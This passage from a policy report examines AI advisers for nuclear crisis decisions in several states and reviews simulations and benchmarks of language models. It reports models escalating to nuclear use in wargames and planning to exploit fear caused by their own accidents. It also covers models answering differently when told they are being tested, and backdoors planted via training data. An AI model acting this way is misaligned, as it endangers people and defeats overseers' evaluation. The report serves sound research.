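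Pakistan's official statements are, if anything, stricter than India's. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, quotes Pakistan's support for "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which calls for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Like the American promise, the document covers advice, which India's statement doesn't mention. Neither text explains what a human would have to do to satisfy it.

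Experts in Pakistan have mostly written about the dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2025), from the Islamabad think tank ISSI, warns that giving machines autonomy over critical decisions would make misinterpretation and false alerts more likely. This is a stronger argument against automatic launch than against a tool whose output an officer has time to examine, though an officer in South Asia might not have that time.

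### What a flight time of a few minutes does

A simple formula for a missile's flight time shows how short the warning could be. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the path that needs the least energy flies for about √(2d/g), where d is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For the roughly 700 kilometres from Islamabad to New Delhi, this gives √(1,400,000 ÷ 9.8), or 378 seconds. Real flights last somewhat longer because the engines need time to bring the missile up to speed.

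The last column is based on an alert reaching leaders four minutes after launch, the slower of the times reported for China's satellites. Alerts would probably take longer to reach leaders in India and Pakistan, since neither country is known to have satellites that detect missile launches.

| Path | Distance | Approximate flight time | Time left after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul to Pyongyang | 200 km | 3.4 minutes | None |
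| Lahore to New Delhi | 430 km | 4.9 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Islamabad to New Delhi | 700 km | 6.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Tehran to Tel Aviv | 1,600 km | 9.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

Leaders in Delhi and Islamabad don't necessarily need AI more than leaders in Washington do, even though no committee can assess a warning in two minutes. If sending an order and firing a missile takes five minutes, as in the earlier example for China, neither India nor Pakistan could retaliate before the first warheads landed, however good its software was. Faster analysis could help leaders reach a shelter or pass authority to a deputy, but it would add almost nothing to the decision to retaliate that they couldn't learn by waiting for the explosion.

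Checking the advice would be harder still. Two minutes might be enough for one call to a sensor site, like the calls that ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A leader who had to act within that time would in practice either accept the software's advice or ignore it. Ballawar similarly warns that faster response cycles could reduce the room for human deliberation "precisely when it is most needed".

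In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile at 6.43 pm and that the missile hit the ground at 6.50, killing no one. India blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers. A warning tool with a good classifier might have identified the missile from its speed and path within seconds, but the path couldn't show what the warhead contained or whether anyone had meant to fire it. Pakistan's leaders needed to know those two things most, and they waited to find out.

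Demand for advice is therefore likely to shift to the days before an attack, when software could look for signs that the other side was preparing one. Staff would have more time to check the results, but the results would also matter more. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a warning of preparations should at most lead it to disperse its forces. Pakistan has made no such promise, and an alarming forecast could become a reason to strike. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) notes that Pakistan's command system may have to shift suddenly from peace to crisis. That would also give staff little chance to get used to a tool before they had to rely on it.

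### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though outside experts have no serious doubt that it does. It has published no account of who could order their use. Most analysts assume that the prime minister would have to approve, and the little historical evidence supports this. The historian Avner Cohen published an interview with Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to a government minister during the 1973 war. Azaryahu recalled that Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused. This account relies on Azaryahu's memory, decades later, of a conversation among a few people.

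Israel's policy of ambiguity also rules out an official statement on AI, because a government that doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons can't easily promise to keep humans in control of them. The Arms Control Association lists statements by seven nuclear states but none by Israel. Israel's silence isn't evidence of whether it has a nuclear AI adviser, is building one or has rejected the idea.

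There is much more evidence about AI in conventional war. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that the military knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In 2025 +972 and *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts could ask it about the people they were watching.

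The language model is the closest of these to crisis advice, because an analyst might ask it what an opponent intended. Lavender is more useful as a warning about human review. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each strike but did very little to check it. But people who approve many strikes a day, under orders to find more targets, are in a different position from a prime minister considering a single use of a nuclear weapon. The evidence supports the conclusion that AI decision support has been used in conventional war, but it doesn't establish that such tools are being developed or used for nuclear decisions.

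### North Korea

North Korea has published more about who commands its nuclear forces than Israel has. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. A command organisation whose members he appoints helps him make and carry out decisions about these weapons. If North Korea ever built a decision-support tool, this organisation would be an obvious user.

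A better-known provision of the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. Russia's Perimeter system has a similar purpose, but the law doesn't describe any machine. "Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim (pre-delegation), or that equipment sends the order itself. Either way, the provision is about carrying out a decision Kim has already made, so it isn't decision support.

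State media have also described a nuclear management system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". They said in March 2023 that drills had verified its reliability, and in April 2024 they reported an exercise in which rocket units switched to a nuclear counterattack after an alarm and fired at an island 352 kilometres away. The exercise suggests that North Korea has a procedure for passing orders to its rocket units and has practised it. We don't know how well the procedure would work during an attack, because the only accounts come from the North Korean government, which wants its enemies to believe it works. The published descriptions cover alarms, orders and launches, but not AI or software that assesses threats.

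Most of the evidence on AI in North Korea comes from scientific papers. In a study for 38 North, a website about North Korea, Hyuk Kim (2024) found research on wargame simulation using reinforcement learning, as well as on reactor safety and surveillance. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un inspected attack drones that state media said used AI, and he said unmanned equipment and AI should have top priority. The wargame research could one day contribute to a planning tool, and it counts as "research" on military decision support in general. It doesn't show that anyone in North Korea has tried to use AI to advise Kim Jong Un on nuclear weapons.

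## Can current models advise in a nuclear crisis? The proposal and the tests

No published experiment shows whether a language model would help people make better decisions in a nuclear crisis. Researchers have put models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers and asked them multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, and the results give little reason to trust the models tested as crisis advisers. But supporters want models to tell human planners how an opponent is likely to react, and neither kind of test comes very close to that task.

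### The Heritage proposal

The strongest public case for using AI to advise in a nuclear crisis comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a war could escalate and how an adversary might respond to American strikes. He accepts that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he wants commanders to treat the model as "a single input".

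His main example is a war with China in which American planners are considering a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island. The program would combine models of Chinese decision-making with profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on both sides and how much each side believes it has at stake. It would then estimate the chance of each Chinese response. Peters gives some made-up results:

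- large-scale conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan: 68%
- no response: 20%
- a nuclear attack on the American base in Guam: 10%
- a nuclear attack on Hawaii: 2%

In his other example, China has already used a nuclear weapon and the president wants to retaliate without widening the war. The program would estimate which strike was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

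Peters argues that nuclear strategy is fundamentally about anticipating how an adversary will respond to largely unprecedented events, so if AI can do that better than humans, it would be irresponsible not to use it. His description of strategy is hard to dispute, since planners have to make these guesses anyway. A general who tells the president that China "probably" won't go nuclear is also making a forecast, just a vaguer one. The argument is weaker on AI's abilities, because Peters offers no evidence that AI forecasts better than humans. His plan also depends on the percentages being roughly right and on commanders not giving them too much weight.

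It would be very hard to verify the percentages. In the Hainan example, the two nuclear responses add up to a 12% chance of a nuclear attack on American territory. A president might approve the strike at 2% and cancel it at 12%, so an error of that size could change the decision. Nobody will carry out repeated strikes to check the figure, and even if the true chance was 12% each time, 20 strikes would still have about an 8% chance of drawing no nuclear response (0.88^20). Past crises aren't a clean test either, because a language model's training data probably includes how they ended. A model that predicts the Soviet Union will withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962 may only be reproducing that data.

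### Three models as national leaders

Peters himself cites a King's College London study in which, he writes, AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. He takes it as a reason not to let computers decide. In that study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

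Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline written into the scenario. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how credible its opponent was.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
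3. It announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and adjusted each side's territory and forces. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more severe than the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The table covers each model's 14 appearances as a leader, and a game in which a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

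| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear action into it. Eight of the options involved a concession, and no model chose any of them in any game.

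GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Real crises often have deadlines, so a test without one could make a model like this look much safer than it is. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

### Did the models cause the escalation, or did the game?

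The rules explain some of the escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear weapons gained extra ground against conventional forces. They also destroyed forces on both sides, but victory depended on territory. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalation gained territory.

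A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

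League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute it to the training data, which contains much more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be partly true. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which change mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways.

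Other simulations have had mixed results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. But models have also escalated in simulations other than Payne's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five older models all escalated at first and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 models that were newer at the time.

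Peters cares most about whether a model can predict what an opponent will do. Payne's game tested this on every turn. On a scale where all-out war scored 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but errors of this size are enough to confuse major conventional operations, which scored 80, with the lowest level of nuclear signalling, which scored 125. The average errors were much smaller than the gap between nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use, which began at 450.

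The models' worst forecasting errors came when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 went straight to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike but forecast only a threat, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war.

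These are the moments when a president would most need a good forecast. A model that predicts the other side will keep doing what it has been doing will be right on most days of a crisis, but could still miss the day the other side decides to launch. Humans make this mistake too, and because no human forecasters played the same turns, we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have done better. The opponents were also language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a government.

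### Playing a leader and advising one

A model that often uses nuclear weapons when it plays a president won't necessarily recommend them as often to a real one. In Payne's game, no one could object to a model's chosen action before it took effect, but a real president can reject an adviser's suggestion, ask for alternatives or consult somebody else. Payne's prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk, so a model that played him aggressively was partly following instructions. The descriptions don't explain all of the models' behavior, though, because each model kept its own style whichever side it played.

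Some aggression could be useful for Peters's purposes. Planners would learn nothing from a simulated Chinese leader who always backed down. They need a model that is accurate about violent opponents, and training it to be restrained might make it less accurate. GPT-5.2, the most restrained of the three in open-ended games, also tended to expect too much restraint from others. Payne suspects its restraint comes from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support, citing an earlier study in which the model that escalated most was the only one without this training.

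Jensen and Atalan warn in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* that a decision-support tool might recommend coercion with unwarranted confidence. The danger then depends on how the person reading the recommendation reacts. Payne's game didn't test this risk, because the models played the leaders and had no person to advise.

### A benchmark that asks for recommendations

A newer test, the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, comes closer to testing advice. CSIS and Scale AI, which also markets AI planning tools to the military, launched it on 3 December 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes its 151 scenarios, which two international relations experts wrote. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the prompt names a nuclear-armed state, and the model must recommend one of five courses of action: no escalation, threatening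 conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other scenarios cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and several Chinese models, answered every prompt five times with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never recommended using them. Threats were much more common, and between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons.

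Part of the difference between this result and Payne's 95% is arithmetic. Each benchmark test is a single question, while an average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a decision to use nuclear weapons, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31). The scoring, the roles and the chain of moves and countermoves could account for the rest. Whatever the full explanation, *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) goes too far in saying that Payne's simulation "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo.

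The benchmark's most worrying result for crisis advice is that the models answer inconsistently. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who disliked the first answer could ask again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in a given situation, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8^5). Consistency alone doesn't make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

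The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. That may be reasonable, since the two countries have different forces and policies, and the models did take some of this into account. In a small sample where Jensen and colleagues let them reject the listed options, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which reports on an earlier CSIS benchmark, found a different pattern, with all eight models giving more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China. Both results can be correct, because the earlier test used older models and asked about foreign policy in general, but a buyer couldn't use one result to predict the other.

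The benchmark can't show which model gives the best advice, because it has no correct answers and no human experts have answered the same questions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support. The benchmark also doesn't test Peters's idea directly, because its questions are about what a country should do and he wants to know what a country will do. A planner could ask a model to advise North Korea and treat the answer as a forecast, but the forecast would depend heavily on which company's model the planner used.

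### Would a model behave the same way outside a test?

A model may answer differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) put 20 models, including some newer than Payne's, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in the role of a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The scenarios did not mention nuclear weapons. He set five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to high or low, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario, then repeated the ratings with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

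The extra sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war. It also changed which factor had the largest effect, which was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence and civilian victims for 12 models with it.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, and his sentence was much blunter than the hints in an ordinary test. But the result is a problem for every experiment of this kind, because a model that looks restrained in a benchmark might weigh the same facts differently when a staff officer consults it during a real standoff. Language can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

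No one seems to have run a comparable nuclear-crisis test on the newest models. They may well forecast better than the three models Payne tested, so his results are weak evidence against a tool the Pentagon might build next year.

### What people do with AI advice

Peters's safeguard is that commanders would treat the model as one input among several. The experiment on West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues did not involve nuclear weapons, but it gives some idea of whether they would. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw the advice and could change their answer.

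Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of those trials. Across the whole experiment, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they were almost twice as likely to switch when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing.

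It makes sense to consider testing when the test resembles the job. A nuclear adviser could pass thousands of simulated crises and earn the same trust, even though nobody had compared its forecasts with a real nuclear war. Its users would also have no equivalent of the guide. Judging a forecast of a 10% chance that China will attack Guam would be more like the harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and participants could not verify the advice.

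Commanders could also trust the tool too little. If they trusted a machine less than human advisers, as players did in the State Department exercise described earlier, they might ignore a good forecast, which would make the tool useless rather than dangerous. People did not choose between nuclear options with a language model's help in either experiment, so the rate of automation bias in that setting is unknown.

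### Could a tool make a crisis safer?

Supporters of AI advice can reply that these tests mostly measure general-purpose models in games, and that a purpose-built tool could make a nuclear crisis less dangerous by giving leaders more time, suggesting options they had missed or challenging a false warning. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that faster analysis of warning data could give leaders longer to decide and de-escalate, though a false positive could have the opposite effect. Agahi also thinks AI could improve how staff verify and present warning information.

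Nazir and Imtiaz describe a more specific design called "default-to-delay". When the data look anomalous, the system would automatically slow the process down instead of raising a faster alarm. This might have helped with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the warning screens disagreed with the sensors. But a real nuclear attack would also produce anomalous data, and an opponent who knew the rule could feed the system such data to buy time. A country that relies on hidden submarines could accept that risk more easily than one that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive.

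No published experiment appears to have tested a tool built to do any of this in a nuclear crisis. The indirect evidence is thin:

- **More time.** In a Taiwan crisis exercise that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, hosted in 2024, participants delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That is a real slowdown, but it came from doubts about the AI, and it would be harmful if leaders had only minutes.
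- **More options.** When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in a small sample, they got 40 alternatives, only 12 of them about escalation. Most combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Nobody checked whether a human staff would have thought of them anyway.
- **Challenging a false signal.** Payne's simulated accidents come closest. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the more severe action and couldn't tell that it was unintended. Some models then planned to exploit the fear that their own accidents had caused.

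More options could also make matters worse, since a president with six minutes to decide may be better off with three options than with thirty. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots.

A direct test wouldn't be especially hard to design. Researchers could give the same crisis to many teams of experienced officers and officials, let half of them use the tool, and give some teams a false warning or a confidently wrong forecast. They could then compare how accurately the teams predicted the other side's moves, how long they took, how many options they considered and how often they caught the error. Jensen and colleagues list expert answers and studies of humans working with models among the next steps for their benchmark. Until somebody runs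 a test like this, we won't know whether Peters's condition holds.

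## What stands in the way of building these tools

Before a tool that did well in such a test could be used on a president's conference call, someone would have to certify it, find data for it and connect it to old equipment. Several offices would have to agree on it, and a leader would have to want its advice. These barriers mostly hold back official tools built into the nuclear command system. They do much less to stop a staff officer from asking a general-purpose chatbot. Most of the evidence is American.

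### Certifying software for nuclear work

American nuclear command rests on what Hays calls the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always work as ordered and never work without the president's authorisation. Nuclear surety is the regime meant to guarantee both, along with the weapons' safety and security. Hays writes that it leaves "no margin for error". The armed services use nuclear certification to confirm that equipment, software and crews meet the regime's requirements.

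Rule-based software fits this process fairly well. Reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and a test result stays valid until somebody changes the program. A language model has no line of code that stops it from inventing a radar report. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted in training, and engineers can't fully explain why it gave a particular answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that an attacker could plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, and that the opacity of large models could keep anyone from noticing. This opacity makes the "never" half of the rule the hardest to meet, because certifiers have to show that a dangerous fault is absent.

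Testing can partly replace explanation, but it takes many tests. If a tool passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 crises therefore takes about 3,000 simulated crises without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. The simulations would also have to resemble real crises. If the supplier then retrained the model, the results would apply only to the old version.

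STRATCOM's known testing rules suit equipment that changes slowly. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes 2026) examines a June 2020 instruction that the command released under freedom of information law. (Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute and is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) The services first run enough tests to estimate a weapon's reliability, then test again each year to see whether it has declined. They also estimate how often crews would receive a valid launch order and carry out every step in time. The instruction has no measures for AI, such as its rate of false alarms or how well it performs on inputs designed to mislead it, though Hayes notes that STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since.

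A crisis-advice tool would fall outside these measurements anyway, because they start only when a command centre transmits the order. Certifiers could hold any software inside the command system to the standard for weapons, which a language model would struggle to meet. Or they could treat a program that can't send orders as an ordinary planning aid, and certification would then be a weak barrier. The directives that might settle this are classified. A Space Force squadron accepted machine-learning software for missile warning in 2025, which suggests that such software can pass some kind of approval when its job is narrow and data from a separate sensor can contradict its output.

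Developers could make certification easier by freezing the model, so that testers and users had the same version, and by keeping it off the circuits that carry orders. The Federation of American Scientists also wants tests with real operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on both the software and its users. These tests would show how often a person and a machine make mistakes together, though they wouldn't explain the model's reasoning.

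The record of the existing system's performance has gaps too. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90% of the time and a crew with an 85% chance of receiving and acting on a valid order. Together they succeed 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85), but STRATCOM's reliability figure for the weapon excludes the crew. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the officers who assess warnings or advise the president either. Outsiders therefore can't judge the performance of the human system that an AI tool would be compared with.

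### Too little data, and most of it secret

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, against a country that had none. A model that forecasts nuclear escalation therefore has to learn from crises that ended without nuclear use, and there haven't been many.

There have been too few of those crises to estimate the chance of nuclear use precisely. Historians disagree about which confrontations to count, but suppose there have been 20 comparable nuclear crises, all of which ended without nuclear use. At 95% confidence, the chance of nuclear use per crisis could then be anywhere from zero to about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Peters's invented forecasts for an attack on Hainan, 2% for Hawaii and 10% for Guam, both fall within that range. More computing power wouldn't narrow the range, though detailed knowledge of a particular opponent might.

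Missile-warning programs have more real data to learn from. Satellites record thousands of possible missile events a month, and tests and conventional wars supply plenty of real launches. A program can learn from these what a missile looks like, but designers have to use simulations to teach it what a large nuclear attack looks like, because there are no real examples.

Secrecy also divides up the data that do exist. According to Hayes, STRATCOM withheld some unclassified parts of its testing instruction because together they would have revealed classified relationships. Officials call this the "mosaic" theory, and it is a serious problem for AI, whose main attraction is that it combines scattered facts. A model trained on many harmless-looking files could need a higher classification than any of them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a poorly secured model could leak technical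 data about nuclear weapons, and that a proper evaluation might require highly sensitive military information. Cotton's request for advanced computing platforms at several classification levels suggests that STRATCOM already faces this problem.

Even data inside the system can be hard to combine. STRATCOM's instruction requires separate reliability databases for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and gravity bombs, with the reasons for each test failure. But the services choose their own methods for estimating how well crews handle launch orders, subject to STRATCOM's approval, and Hayes doubts that the results are consistent.

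Wargames are the usual substitute for experience of nuclear war. STRATCOM runs two a year, which would produce only 20 in a decade, so developers would also need computer simulations, which have their designers' assumptions built in. Tools for tasks that need less data are easier to build. Software that finds an opponent's past statements, or checks whether two reports describe the same missile, doesn't need examples of nuclear war.

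### Connecting to a patchwork

The American nuclear command system has more than 200 components, which have "no one operating system or coding language", according to a description Hayes quotes. He writes that many of them began as analogue equipment and are only now becoming digital. General Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he hadn't lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months as STRATCOM's commander, but that he couldn't effectively explain why the system worked so well, because it had been built 50 years earlier in many different ways.

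AI needs digital data in a form it can read. Engineers who want to supply it with data from an old radio link or a stand-alone computer have to build a converter, prove that it doesn't disturb the original equipment, and protect it from hackers. How much this matters depends on the tool. Software that rerouted messages across the whole network would need many connections. A tool that gives advice might need only warning data, the status of American forces and some intelligence reports, which staff could transfer by hand in a crisis that lasted for days.

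This barrier is the most likely to weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Hyten expected the old system to need replacing in about a decade, and the new ground software for missile-warning satellites shows how an ordinary upgrade can introduce machine learning.

Replacing the old equipment could remove a useful safeguard. Hayes suggests that the system's separate, loosely connected channels provide redundancy because they don't work together technically. A fault in one is unlikely to spread to the others. Hays warns that digital equipment brings cyber and supply-chain problems that the analogue systems either didn't have or had in a different form. If an AI layer joined the channels, engineers would have to deliberately recreate the separation that the current system was never designed to provide.

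### Who would commission a tool?

If STRATCOM wanted software to support the president's conference calls, it would need an armed service or a defence agency to pay for it, because STRATCOM doesn't buy its own command equipment. The Pentagon's AI office would probably expect a say in testing. The most important user works in the White House and isn't part of the Pentagon.

The Pentagon made STRATCOM's commander the lead for the whole nuclear command system in 2018, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities still belong to other organisations. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists says five bodies should jointly write guidance on assessing AI risks: STRATCOM, DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that looks after the warheads. The AI office would then apply the guidance with STRATCOM. The proposal also notes that the Nuclear Weapons Council, which brings together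 the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to approve requirements and trade-offs, has no members chosen for their knowledge of AI, and recommends adding DARPA and the AI office.

Divided ownership probably slows such projects down, but it is impossible to say by how much. Audit evidence also supports this, though only indirectly. JADC2, the data-sharing effort that Congress's auditor criticised in 2025, still lacked a guiding framework despite having much more political attention than an AI tool for nuclear decisions would get. There is no public example of such a tool failing because offices couldn't agree on it.

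Past reforms suggest that it usually takes an embarrassing failure to overcome these divisions. The Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009, after a series of failures in handling nuclear weapons and a critical inquiry. It would be better to decide who is responsible for nuclear AI before a similar failure occurs.

Some of the division is deliberate, though. During the Cold War, NORAD assessed whether an attack was under way, and Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, would have carried out the response. Hays writes that this separation was meant to reduce the risk of automatic or accidental launch. A single program that characterised an attack and then proposed strikes would combine the two jobs, even if the commands stayed separate. If the program wrongly concluded that an attack was real, its strike options would be based on that mistake.

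### Leaders who seldom practise

Presidents rarely take part in nuclear exercises themselves. Jimmy Carter took more interest than most and had his national security adviser run unannounced evacuation drills at the White House. The drills exposed weaknesses in the plans for getting leaders to safety, according to Hays. Ronald Reagan reportedly asked his advisers pointed questions about computer security after watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a nuclear command computer.

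Lack of practice is a bigger problem for an AI tool than for a book of strike plans. A user learns when to trust a forecaster by seeing many forecasts and how they turned out. A president who attended one exercise a year would see four in a term. That is too few to tell a good tool from a lucky one, and the next president would have to start over.

Because the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, nobody can require the president to consult a computer. A president who dislikes machine advice could make years of development useless, and one who likes it too much would be just as free to rely on it. There is little evidence of what leaders want, because the players in the State Department exercise weren't heads of government.

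Staff could get around the problem by using the tool themselves and telling the president only their conclusions. This is more realistic than expecting a president to question a language model while missiles are in flight, but it would make the AI's influence harder for the president to see.

Leaders might have more use for information about their own side. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of President Kennedy's advisers felt at times that they were losing control of American nuclear forces. Hays reports that Air Force commanders had authorised aggressive bomber alerts without explicit presidential approval. A tool that tracked American movements and flagged those that might look like preparations for an attack would have addressed that problem, with much less guesswork than forecasting what Moscow would do.

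### Two fields that know little about each other

Nuclear planners need to know how a model can fail, and AI developers need to know what a nuclear staff does with a warning, but few people know both. After a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first group on a training programme for mid-career national security staff, Murphy argued in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to build a shared understanding. Murphy works at the Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the programme. The programme shows that specialists see a gap, but not how large it is inside STRATCOM. Cotton's statement that the command needed data scientists with AI expertise is better evidence of its size.

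The people hired to build these tools also need access to secrets. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the AI company Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a clearance for Top Secret work. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Engineers without clearance can build a general model, but they can't see the data or procedures they would need to judge whether it works in a nuclear headquarters.

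Training is cheap compared with satellites or submarines, so governments could reduce this barrier fairly quickly. The training would be more useful if AI specialists attended nuclear exercises and planners helped write the tests. Officers could learn what a hallucination is in a short course, but they would need practice to recognise one in a plausible intelligence summary.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

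Private companies build the most capable language models and decide how to train them and on what terms to sell them. In 2026 this led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks. A nuclear scenario came up in the dispute, but it involved shooting down missiles rather than advising a president.

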